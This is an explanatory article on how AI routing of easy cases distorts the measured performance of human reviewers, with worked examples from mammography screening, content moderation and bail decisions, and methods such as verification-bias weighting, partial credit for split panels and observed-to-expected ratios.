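# Judging human overseers fairly when AI routes them only the hard cases

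## How AI routing changes a reviewer's score without any change in skill

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law requires it. These people, called overseers, do different jobs. A reviewer decides individual cases that the system passes on, such as a reported social media post or a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). A monitor watches a running system for rare events and responds to alerts. A red-teamer tries to find a system's faults before other people do, often by attacking it.

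Organisations usually judge overseers by how many of their decisions were right, how many problems they caught, and how many false alarms they raised. These scores depend on the cases as well as the person. When an AI system starts settling the routine cases and leaves the rest to people, every reviewer's caseload changes, and their scores can move by several points even if their judgment stays the same.

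### How routing works

Routing is how an AI system divides cases between those it settles itself and those it sends to a person. The system typically gives each case a number, the routing score, and compares it with a cut-off. In the simplest arrangement, the system clears every case at or below the cut-off and sends the rest to a person. Raising the cut-off leaves people with fewer and more suspicious cases. Other systems use two cut-offs. They clear cases below the lower one, act on their own on cases above the higher one, and send people the cases in between. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes something close to this for Facebook. The software might remove a post it rated as almost certain to break the rules, and it queued less certain cases for a person.

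Meta has since moved much more of the work to AI. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its content rules and rely less on outside vendors. The AI would take on repetitive reviews of graphic material, and areas such as scams and drug sales where offenders keep changing tactics. People would still make the riskiest decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts. By June the company aimed to have AI handle more than 90% of the review workload for some content formats by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times story relayed in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). In practice, people may not handle all the appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users could often appeal a wrongful ban only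 through more AI.

Breast screening has a milder form of routing, in which radiologists can still read the examinations that AI tags as normal. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites, where an AI system tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. Radiologists using the AI display spent a median of 16 seconds on the tagged examinations and 30 seconds on unclassified ones. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviews such studies and concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader and triage tool, but not as a replacement for the radiologist.

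### The basic measures

Scoring begins by sorting decisions into four groups. A reviewer can flag a real problem, miss a real problem, flag a harmless case or pass a harmless case. The common measures are all ratios of these counts:

- Prevalence is the share of cases in the caseload that truly contain the problem.
- Sensitivity is the share of true problems that the reviewer flags.
- Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer passes.
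- Flag rate is the share of all cases that the reviewer flags, rightly or wrongly. In mammography a flag means calling the woman back for more tests, so radiologists know this as the recall rate.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be real problems.
- Raw accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right.

Screening programmes also use a detection rate, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened. Of the 11 breast screening guidelines covered in the review *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening*, all use the recall rate as a quality measure, 10 use the detection rate and 7 use positive predictive value. Some programmes apply these measures to named doctors. In the United States, the middle 80% of physicians find between 2.4 and 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screens, and *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing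 Physician-Level Screening Performance* uses 2.4 as the benchmark for an individual radiologist.

Flag rate, detection rate and predictive value are known to change with prevalence. Sensitivity and specificity also change under AI routing, although they are generally considered more stable, so comparing reviewers on those two measures instead of flag rate does not solve the problem. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a primer for clinicians, treats the two as "inherently stable" for practical purposes, but concedes in a parenthesis that the make-up of the population can shift them.

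### The same readings, scored twice

The clearest evidence comes from *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a study of where to set the cut-off for a machine that clears low-risk mammograms without a human reading. The researchers took 114,229 screening mammograms from a single site, from 2006 to 2023. Radiologists had already read all of them in ordinary care, with no triage. The researchers then ran Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year, on the same images and simulated what would have happened at different cut-offs. They counted a case as cancer if tissue analysis confirmed it within 12 months of the screen, which gave 864 cancers.

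At a cut-off of 0.20, the machine would have settled 85,220 mammograms and left 29,009 for the radiologists. The radiologists' original decisions divide as follows.

| | All mammograms | Settled by the machine (0.20 or below) | Kept for radiologists (above 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, flagged | 716 | 141 | 575 |
| Cancer, missed | 148 | 82 | 66 |
| No cancer, flagged | 9,176 | 5,803 | 3,373 |
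| No cancer, passed | 104,189 | 79,194 | 24,995 |
| Total | 114,229 | 85,220 | 29,009 |

These counts, and the matching counts for a lower and a higher cut-off, let us score the radiologists on the full caseload and on the cases each cut-off would have left them. The percentages below are recalculated from the paper's counts.

| Measure | All cases | Above 0.05 | Above 0.20 | Above 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
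| Mammograms | 114,229 | 73,102 | 29,009 | 6,723 |
| Prevalence | 0.76% | 1.11% | 2.21% | 5.79% |
| Flag rate | 8.7% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 21.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 19.8 | 55.3 |
| Sensitivity | 82.9% | 84.2% | 89.7% | 95.6% |
| Specificity | 91.9% | 90.7% | 88.1% | 83.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 7.2% | 9.2% | 14.6% | 26.2% |
| Raw accuracy | 91.8% | 90.6% | 88.1% | 84.2% |

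The radiologists had finished reading before anyone applied the AI score, so the score could not have affected their decisions. Every decision counted in the right column is also counted in the left. The whole shift between the columns is a selection effect, meaning a difference in scores that comes from which cases a person received and not from how well they judged them.

A routing cut-off can make radiologists seem better or worse when only their mix of cases has changed. A manager who treated the figures for all cases as "before" and those for a cut-off of 0.20 as "after", without considering routing, could conclude that the radiologists had got worse, because their flag rate had risen by more than half and their accuracy had dropped by nearly four points. The same manager could also conclude that they had improved, because they were finding three times as many cancers per 1,000 cases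 and missing a smaller share of them.

The benchmark for individual doctors also becomes unreliable. Among the mammograms kept for radiologists, they found 19.8 cancers per 1,000, far above the usual American range. Among those the machine would have settled, the same radiologists had found 1.7 per 1,000, below the benchmark of 2.4. If a programme gave one doctor the suspicious mammograms and had another recheck the cleared ones as a safety measure, the first would appear excellent and the second would appear to be failing, even if the two were equally good.

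A reviewer's score can also improve while results for patients get worse. The 141 cancers that radiologists had flagged among the cases the machine settled would have gone unread. Together, the machine and radiologists would have found 575 of the 864 cancers, or 67%, while the radiologists' own sensitivity rose to 90%. Radiologists might read a smaller and richer caseload more attentively and recover some of the 66 cancers they had missed in it. Bernstein and colleagues modelled recoveries of 10% to 70% and stressed that the true figure is unknown. Even at 70%, the machine and radiologists would together find only 72% of the cancers.

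### Why some scores rise and others fall

Routing changes two things about a caseload: how many problems it contains, and what the problems and the harmless cases look like. It is possible to separate them. The arithmetic, which *How does age affect baseline screening mammography performance measures?* lays out for breast screening, comes down to two lines:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

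accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Suppose sensitivity and specificity stay at their values for the full caseload, 82.9% and 91.9%, and only the prevalence rises, from 0.76% to the 2.21% of the kept pile. The detection rate then goes from 6.3 to 18.3 per 1,000, close to the actual 19.8, so higher prevalence explains almost all of the tripling in cancers found. The flag rate reaches only 9.7%, compared with the actual 13.6%, so prevalence explains about a fifth of the rise in flags. It explains almost none of the fall in accuracy, which goes from 91.8% to 91.7% in this calculation but actually fell to 88.1%.

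The rest of the change in score comes from how the cases look. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain the mechanism for medical tests in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, and it carries over to human readers. Disease usually lies on a continuum from clearly absent to clearly present, and any test has some error, so the test most often misclassifies people whose true state is close to the dividing line. How well it performs in a given group therefore depends on how many of the group are near that line. A test tends to show higher sensitivity and lower specificity in a group already filtered for risk than in the general population.

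The mammograms fit this account. Cancers that are faint to Mirai tend to be faint to radiologists too. Radiologists had caught 63% of the cancers in the mammograms that Mirai would have settled, and 90% of those in the mammograms kept for human review. Routing therefore removes many of the cancers that people miss, which raises sensitivity. A healthy breast with a high score often has something in it that resembles a tumour, and radiologists had wrongly flagged 11.9% of the healthy cases kept for review, against 6.8% of those Mirai would have settled. Removing the obviously healthy cases leaves the deceptive ones, so specificity falls. Raw accuracy falls with it, because about 98% of the mammograms are free of cancer even after routing. In a caseload where most cases were real problems, accuracy would follow sensitivity instead.

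Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses. Where specificity was linked to prevalence, it fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each extra percentage point of prevalence. In the mammograms it fell much more, by about 2.6 points. A likely reason is that clinics ordinarily select patients only loosely, by symptoms or referral, whereas a routing score selects cases using the same image the reviewer will judge.

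This is also why correcting for prevalence alone would be unfair. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed fixed, positive predictive value would have risen from 7.2% to 18.8% in the higher-prevalence caseload, but it rose only to 14.6%. A supervisor who adjusted only for prevalence would conclude that the radiologists were raising too many false alarms, when their caseload simply no longer included the easy negatives. A proper correction has to account for case difficulty as well as prevalence.

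The German data allow a partial check at other sites and with a different AI system. In that study the software scored every examination but showed the result only to radiologists who opened the AI display. For the 201,079 women whose radiologists both reported without it, the recall rate was 3.8% and the detection rate 6.0 per 1,000. If only the 93,915 of these women whom the software had not tagged as normal are counted, the same decisions give a recall rate of 7.0% and a detection rate of 12.5 per 1,000. These figures are also recalculated from published counts. The comparison is imperfect because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI display, and because in Germany a panel decides on recall, not one reader. Still, both rates rose, as expected from the American figures.

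### Three meanings of "hard"

People often call the cases that AI leaves to humans "hard", which can mean at least three things that affect scores differently. The case may be likely to contain a problem, like a mammogram with a high risk score. The AI may be uncertain about it. Or a mistake may have serious consequences, whatever the odds of making one.

Real systems route cases by a mix of likelihood, uncertainty and potential harm. On its page about how it prioritises content, Meta lists the severity of possible harm, how fast a post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules, and says that people get the posts whose sentiment, language or imagery makes them difficult to classify. Eisemann and colleagues describe "decision referral", in which AI handles the examinations it is confident are normal and those it finds highly suspicious, while radiologists get the uncertain ones.

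In a made-up example, a platform has 1,000 posts and one reviewer whose habits never change. The AI sorts the posts into bands.

| AI score | Posts | Violations: caught / present | Harmless posts: wrongly flagged / present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 10 / 20 | 8 / 780 |
| Middle | 100 | 28 / 40 | 18 / 60 |
| High | 100 | 88 / 90 | 6 / 10 |

If the platform routes by likelihood, the machine clears the low band and the reviewer gets the other 200 posts. If it routes by uncertainty, the machine also removes the high band without human review, and the reviewer gets only the middle 100. If it routes by cost, the reviewer might get every post from an account with a large following. In this example, half the posts in each band come from such accounts, and they are neither easier nor harder to judge than the others.

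| What the reviewer receives | Posts | Flag rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 15.8% | 84.0% | 96.2% | 94.4% |
| Likely violations | 200 | 70.0% | 89.2% | 65.7% | 81.0% |
| Uncertain cases | 100 | 46.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Costly cases | 500 | 15.8% | 84.0% | 96.2% | 94.4% |

Routing by likelihood raises sensitivity, as it did with the mammograms. Routing by uncertainty lowers it, because the AI has already handled the blatant violations the reviewer would almost never have missed. Routing by the stakes of an error leaves every rate unchanged, but each error now does more damage, which none of these measures reflects.

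The reversal in sensitivity also occurs in the real mammography data. When the machine clears every mammogram scoring at or below 0.05, the radiologists' sensitivity rises from 82.9% to 84.2%. Suppose the machine also recalled every woman scoring above 0.50 without a radiologist, which Bernstein and colleagues did not propose. The radiologists would then read only the 66,379 mammograms in between, where their same readings give a sensitivity of 73.7%, an apparent decline caused entirely by the second cut-off.

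In practice, the harm from mistakes is seldom spread as evenly across cases as in the example. Wrong decisions on appeals against disabled accounts do a lot of harm. A person or an automated system has also already found a violation in each of these cases, so the mix of clear and doubtful ones differs from that in other work. Reviewers on the same team may also get different mixes. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, automation sends content to reviewers with the right subject and language expertise, so a reviewer of terrorist material in one language and a reviewer of spam in another may never see comparable work.

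Comparisons between people and the AI itself have the same problem. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that in November 2026 Meta defended its new systems against criticism from its own staff by stating that they make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. This comparison is fair only if both judged the same posts rather than their own caseloads, and the statement doesn't make clear which was the case. In the example above, under routing by uncertainty, the AI passes all 800 low-scoring posts and removes all 100 high-scoring ones. It makes 30 mistakes in those 900 posts, an accuracy of 96.7%, while the reviewer's accuracy is 70% on the posts routed to them. But the reviewer would have made 26 mistakes on the AI's 900 posts.

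## Finding out which decisions were right

Every score in the previous section depends on knowing which decisions were right. Bernstein and colleagues could check for cancers that tissue analysis confirmed within 12 months. Most organisations have less evidence. To count a reviewer's errors, they need a reference answer for each decision, which is the verdict they treat as correct. If they obtain these answers more often for one kind of decision than another, or from people who make the same mistakes as the reviewer, the score will be skewed before anyone adjusts it for difficulty.

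### Outcomes that appear after only one decision

A judge deciding on bail has to predict whether a defendant will return to court, but the court finds out whether the prediction was right only if the judge releases the defendant. Because the judge chooses whom to release, the defendants whose behaviour is known are not a random sample. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its name.

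The same thing happens wherever a decision can prevent the event it concerns. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a lender that had repayment records only for the loans its officers had approved. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of online fraud, where AI handles most purchases and analysts see perhaps the hardest 5%. A purchase can turn out to be fraudulent only if nobody declined it. In content moderation, a removed post can no longer do harm, so a reviewer judged only by later harm could get a perfect record by removing everything.

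In medicine it is often the other way round. A woman recalled after a mammogram has further tests, which usually show whether she has cancer. A missed cancer may not be found for months, so a radiologist who recalls too few women can look good for a while. Some medical outcomes are never known. After a cardiac arrest, doctors who expect no recovery may withdraw life support, and then nobody can observe whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) treats this as an especially high-stakes case of selective labels.

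Some comparisons are still possible. Suppose reviewers A and B each get 1,000 posts, assigned at random so that both sets contain about the same unknown number of harmful posts, H. A removes 200 posts, and 40 of the 800 left up turn out to be harmful. B removes 300, and 30 of the 700 left up turn out to be harmful.

A must have caught H − 40 harmful posts. The rest of A's removals, 200 − (H − 40) = 240 − H, were mistakes. Adding the 40 harmful posts A missed gives 280 − H errors. The same steps give B 330 − H wrongful removals and 360 − H errors in all. We can't work out either reviewer's error rate without knowing H, but H cancels when we subtract A's errors from B's, so we know that B made 80 more errors than A.

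*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result and applies it to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment in a random selection of bail hearings. Although the researchers couldn't know what the defendants given cash bail would have done if released without it, they found that showing the judge the assessment made no significant difference to how often the judge decided wrongly.

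The two kinds of error need not count equally. In the example, B is the better reviewer if a miss is more than nine times as harmful as a wrongful removal. The calculation also assumes that what happens after a decision doesn't depend on who made it, and that the two caseloads are alike, which random assignment can ensure. If nobody can say which cases are comparable, assessing the decision-maker is "sometimes impossible", according to *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026).

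### Checking flags more often than passes

Even when an organisation could find out the right answers, it may check some cases more thoroughly than others. Flags tend to get more checks than passes, because a flag leads to a biopsy, a complaint or a second look. The resulting distortion is called verification bias. In a made-up example, a reviewer decides 1,000 posts, and a supervisor checks a random half of the flags but only a tenth of the passes.

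| Reviewer's decision | Posts | Posts the supervisor checked | Violations among them | Harmless posts among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 200 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Pass | 800 | 80 | 4 | 76 |

If the supervisor scores only the checked posts, the reviewer's sensitivity is 60 out of 64, or 94%, and the specificity is 76 out of 116, or 66%. The reviewer seems to catch almost everything but raise many false alarms.

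The usual correction is inverse probability weighting, which weights each checked case by one divided by its chance of being checked. Each checked flag had a one-in-two chance, so it counts as two posts, and each checked pass counts as ten. The weighted table has 120 violations caught, 40 missed, 80 harmless posts flagged and 760 passed. Sensitivity drops to 75% and specificity rises to 90%, which reverses the impression that the reviewer was overzealous. The weights can also vary within a caseload. In an example from *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, 109 of the 111 patients with one combination of test results had their disease status checked, so each of them counts as 111/109 of a patient.

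Weighted estimates can be very imprecise when the checks find few misses. Each of the four misses above stands for ten posts. If the supervisor had found three, the estimated sensitivity would have been 80%, and with five it would have been 71%. In a random sample of 80 passes, chance alone could easily produce between one and eight misses, which would give estimates from 92% down to 60%.

Cronin and Vickers (2008) found this problem in published medical research (*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*). One study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no misses among the women it checked. A single miss would have cut the figure to 70%. In a simulated screening study that checked 10% of 5,000 patients, the corrected measure of accuracy was about as precise as it would have been in a study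 of 100 patients who were all checked.

The correction also fails if some kinds of case have no chance of being checked, or if the choice of which cases to check depends on something nobody recorded. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analyses a prostate cancer study in which doctors offered a biopsy to men with a positive result on any of three tests. Of the men who tested negative on all three, 220 had no biopsy and one had a biopsy because software had spotted a lesion on his scan. Weighting would make this one man represent the other 220, although he had the biopsy because he looked different from them. The paper repeats the standard advice to verify a random share of the people who test negative.

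To judge reviewers this way, a supervisor checks a random share of their passes as well as their flags, and records each case's chance of being selected. The supervisor can still look into anything suspicious, but those extra checks should stay out of the score unless their chances of selection are also known. Random selection also makes the checking rule harder for reviewers to exploit.

### Where reference answers come from

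An organisation can get a reference answer from later events, from the people a decision affects, from other experts or from the AI. Each source tends to miss certain errors, and so favours the reviewers who make them.

| Source of the answer | Errors it tends to miss | Reviewers it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Errors whose consequences never appear or appear late | In moderation, those who remove a lot; in screening, those who recall few |
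| Appeals and overturned decisions | Wrongful passes, and wrongful removals that nobody appeals | Those who pass a lot, or whose users rarely appeal |
| A senior reviewer | Errors the senior reviewer also makes | Those who are as strict as the senior reviewer |
| A panel | Errors most of the panel makes | Those who usually side with the majority |
| Agreement with colleagues | Errors the team shares | Those who decide as everyone else does |
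| Agreement with the AI | The AI's own errors | Those who defer to the AI |

Later outcomes depend least on anyone's opinion, but they are affected by luck. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that a decision can be sensible given what the person knew and still turn out badly. For example, a radiologist can correctly judge that a shadow has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being cancer, and it can still turn out to be cancer. Luck matters less over many cases, so outcomes are better for scoring a long record than for criticising a single decision.

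The number of a reviewer's decisions overturned on appeal depends partly on how often users appeal. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly remove 100 posts, and users appeal 60 of the first reviewer's removals but only 10 of the second's. If every appeal succeeds, the first reviewer will have 60 decisions overturned and the second 10. Constantin reports that users could often appeal a wrongful ban only through more AI, which suggests that some appeal results measure agreement with the AI rather than whether the decision was right.

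A senior reviewer is quick and cheap to consult, but their strictness, meaning how little suspicion they need before flagging a case, becomes the standard for everyone else. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) shows how much experts can differ in strictness. The experts rated AI answers to people seeking mental health support on a five-point scale. When one expert gave an answer a 4 for keeping to appropriate boundaries, another gave the same answer a 2 in 96% of cases, so if either had been the senior reviewer, the other would have looked incompetent.

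Panels are more reliable than individuals but can still be wrong. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), two three-member panels of dermatologists agreed on the main diagnosis 71% of the time, while two dermatologists picked at random, one from each panel, agreed 58% of the time. Members of some panels vote separately, while others discuss a case until they reach a consensus, as the eye-disease specialists did in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018). Panels also take more of reviewers' time. Leitão and colleagues note that a team of ten can handle only a tenth as many cases if every member reviews every case.

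Measuring agreement with colleagues takes less extra work if some cases already get more than one review. Agreement can also stand in for outcomes that will never be observed. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, studied a child-maltreatment hotline where an outcome was observed only if a call worker had a report investigated. When a model put the chance of investigation below 5%, they treated the workers' consistent refusal as the right answer. They did this to train a better prediction model, and they acknowledged that the consistency might come from shared misconceptions. Shared misconceptions are a bigger problem when scoring individuals, because a worker who noticed a danger that everyone else overlooked would get a worse score for it.

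### Why hard cases have the least certain answers

When AI settles the clear cases, people get the ones experts are most likely to disagree on. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, tested this on images of skin lesions. They trained 25 neural networks of five designs, then picked 190 images that the networks consistently got wrong and 80 that they all got right. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, diagnosed both sets without seeing the recorded answers.

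The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. The dermatologists' agreement with the recorded diagnosis fell from 0.61 on the easier images to 0.08 on the difficult ones, even though the researchers left out images on which the dermatologists had no majority view. The dermatologists' agreement with each other fell from 0.456 to 0.275. Some images were too blurred to diagnose.

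This does not show that the dermatologists were almost always wrong on the difficult images, because choosing images where every network disagreed with the recorded diagnosis is also a good way to find recorded diagnoses that are wrong. Examining tissue under a microscope is the accepted standard for settling such cases, but it yields only moderate agreement in dermatology, according to *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025). For breast biopsies, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites agreement among pathologists of 75.3% overall but 48% on borderline abnormal cells.

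Errors in the reference answers lower a good reviewer's score. Suppose a reviewer makes the right yes-or-no decision 95% of the time. If 2% of the reference answers are wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the reviewer's, the measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 93%. If routing leaves the reviewer with cases where 10% of the reference answers are wrong, the measured accuracy falls to 86%, although the reviewer is still right 95% of the time.

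Adding experts won't always settle which decision was right. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 29,511 cases in which doctors judged whether an AI's answer to a health question met a given standard, and the doctors split on 22.5% of them. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but an organisation can fix it. A panel should see everything the reviewer saw. If the panel needs more information to decide, the organisation should record that the reviewer didn't have it.

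### How to score a case when the panel splits

The simplest method is to take the majority verdict as correct, but then a 3–2 vote counts the same as a 5–0 vote. Leaving out split cases avoids this, but it also discards many of the cases for which the organisation needs human judgment.

A better option is to give partial credit. If three of five panel members would flag a post and two would pass it, a reviewer earns 0.6 for flagging it and 0.4 for passing it. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* describes similar "soft" measures for AI models, which use the panel's spread of answers instead of a single label.

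The maximum score then depends on the caseload. Someone who always sided with the majority would score 100% on a caseload of only unanimous cases, but 84% on one with 60 unanimous cases and 40 split 3–2. A reviewer who scores 80% on the second caseload is close to the maximum, so the maximum should appear next to the score.

It also helps to report how divided the panel was. Borgohain and Mariathas use the share of pairs of panel members who disagree:

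disagreement = 2 × votes to flag × votes to pass ÷ (n × (n − 1))

Here n is the number of panel members. A 5–0 vote gives 0, a 4–1 vote gives 0.4 and a 3–2 vote gives 0.6. So if each member of a panel split 3–2 were scored against each of the other four, the members' average score would be only 40%.

A vote count doesn't show why the panel split. Three members may be sure a post breaks the rules while two are sure it doesn't, or all five may think either verdict is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares asking raters for one answer with asking them to select every answer they consider reasonable, and finds that a forced choice captures less information when the task is underspecified. If most of a panel accepts both verdicts, neither should count as an error, and the organisation can report such cases separately. Averaging is a poor way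 to resolve real disagreement, because if one expert rates a case 2 and another rates it 4, the average is a 3 that neither would give.

### Why agreement with the AI is the wrong measure

If a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's errors, scoring reviewers by how often they agree with the AI penalises them for doing that job. The measure is tempting because the AI has already answered every case, so it takes no extra work to get answers to compare against. Suppose three reviewers check the same 100 AI verdicts, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong.

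| Reviewer | AI errors caught | Correct AI verdicts overturned | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| Careful | 8 | 2 | 90% | 96% |
| Careless | 0 | 10 | 90% | 80% |

Agreement measures only how often a reviewer accepts the AI's answer, so judging whether they were right to accept or overrule it requires a separate reference answer. The reviewer who accepts everything has the highest agreement but catches no errors. The careful and careless reviewers have the same agreement, although the careful one is far more accurate.

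Routing makes this worse when the AI sends people the cases it is least sure about, because its verdicts on those cases are more likely to be wrong. Using a second AI as the reference may not help much. In Cino and colleagues' study, networks of five different designs got the same images wrong far more often than chance would explain. If two AIs make the same mistake, a reviewer who gets the case right will disagree with both.

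### Estimating accuracy from a few known answers

An organisation often has thousands of decisions by each reviewer, but reference answers for only a few of them and almost no cases that two people have both judged. Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva (2025) developed a method for this situation, called MDE-HYB, in *A Machine Learning Framework for Assessing Experts’ Decision Quality*. It goes further than the method in Geva and Saar-Tsechansky's *Who Is a Better Decision Maker?*, which used past decisions to rank experts without any reference answers. A ranking can identify the better of two reviewers, but it doesn't show whether either is good.

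The method uses machine learning to combine records of past cases, including what each expert decided, with the small set of cases that have reference answers. It then estimates how often each expert is right, including on cases that nobody has checked.

A much simpler calculation shows how a few known answers can help with many unknown ones. Suppose a model predicts the right answer to yes-or-no cases, and the checked cases show that it is right 90% of the time. On the unchecked cases, a reviewer agrees with it 82% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

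agreement = a × m + (1 − a) × (1 − m)

Here a is the reviewer's accuracy and m is the model's. Solving for a gives (0.82 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (2 × 0.9 − 1), or 90%, which is higher than the 82% agreement rate. But if the model and the reviewer tend to fail on the same hard cases, as the networks and dermatologists did, they will agree more often and the formula will overestimate the reviewer's accuracy.

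Dong and colleagues tested their method on partly simulated data built from public data sets, and on decisions by real people. According to *Picking the Right Doctor?*, a summary from Saar-Tsechansky's business school, Texas McCombs, the tests covered sales tax audits, medical diagnoses and an experiment in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The method matched or beat every alternative, with errors up to 95% lower. Its estimates of doctors' misdiagnosis rates were 41% more accurate than those of another algorithm. These are relative improvements, so they don't show whether the estimates are precise enough to distinguish two doctors of similar ability.

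AI routing adds a further difficulty. Dong and colleagues designed the method for experts who handle separate sets of cases. Those sets can still be alike, as when software randomly assigns cases from a team's shared queue, but they differ if reviewers specialise by subject or language. The few known answers may also be unrepresentative, for instance if most come from appeals. In either situation, an apparent difference in skill could come from a difference in the cases.

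### What to record for each case

Most of these corrections need information that is hard to reconstruct later. The routing score means little without the cut-off, and a new version of the model may give the same case a different score. An organisation should keep these details for every case, including those the AI settled itself:

- the routing score, the cut-off or cut-offs in force, the model version and the reason for the routing
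- how the case reached this reviewer, such as by random assignment, language or specialism
- what the reviewer could see, including the AI's verdict and whether it appeared before they decided
- the reviewer's decision, the time it took and the version of the rules they applied
- why someone checked the case, and its chance of being checked
- the source and date of the reference answer, with each panel member's vote
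- any later outcome or appeal, and whether a person or an AI decided the appeal

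## Comparing errors made with errors expected

An organisation that has reference answers and a good record of each case can estimate how many errors an average reviewer would have made on one person's cases. Dividing that person's actual error count by this estimate gives the observed-to-expected ratio. A ratio of 1 means as many errors as expected, 0.9 means 10% fewer and 1.1 means 10% more. Correcting a score for case difficulty is called risk adjustment, and medicine has used it for decades to judge hospitals and surgeons.

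### Where the method comes from

Florence Nightingale compared death rates at London hospitals in the nineteenth century and noted that a fair comparison had to allow for patients' condition on arrival. Normand and Shahian (2007), in *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling*, date modern health care reporting to 1986, when the US government began publishing each hospital's death rate alongside the rate it expected for its patients. Critics complained that the figures, which came from insurance claims, did not allow enough for how ill the patients were, and pointed to a high death rate reported for a hospice. The government suspended the reports in 1994.

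Later work followed the example of heart surgery. Among 7,596 people who had open-heart surgery in New York State in the first half of 1989, hospitals' unadjusted death rates ranged from 2.2% to 14.3%. That year New York became the first jurisdiction to require public reporting of heart-surgery results, according to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026). Surgeons also built models to estimate each patient's risk of death. EuroSCORE, a European model first published in 1999, uses 17 facts about the patient, the heart and the planned operation.

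New York's reports for 2014 to 2016, which supplied the data for *Association Between Cardiac Surgeons’ Number of Years in Practice and Surgical Outcomes*, list each surgeon's observed, expected and risk-adjusted death rates. According to *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care*, New York and four other states calculated the risk-adjusted rate by dividing the observed rate by the expected rate and multiplying the result by the statewide rate.

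Adjusting for how sick patients were can reverse the ranking of two hospitals. In Massachusetts in 2002, 15 patients died within 30 days of heart bypass surgery at each of two hospitals, which Normand and Shahian number 3 and 13. Hospital 3 had the higher death rate, 3.94% against 3.58%. But its patients were sicker, and the model predicted that 2.94% of them would die, compared with 1.91% at Hospital 13. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 1.34 at Hospital 3 and 1.87 at Hospital 13, so Hospital 13 did worse given the patients it treated. Chance could explain much of this, since each hospital had only 15 deaths, and an analysis that allowed for chance did not find either hospital clearly different from the state average.

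### The calculation

For reviewers, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose factors that make a case easier or harder, using only what was fixed before the reviewer opened it.
2. Fit a model to the whole team's checked decisions, to estimate how each factor changes the chance of an error.
3. Use the model to predict the chance of an error on every case in one person's caseload, and add up these chances to get the expected number of errors.
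4. Count the errors the person made on the same cases, and divide that number by the expected number.

If a supervisor checked only some of the cases, the counts of errors made and errors expected must both cover those cases, and must use the weights described earlier if some kinds of decision were more likely to be checked.

The usual model for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

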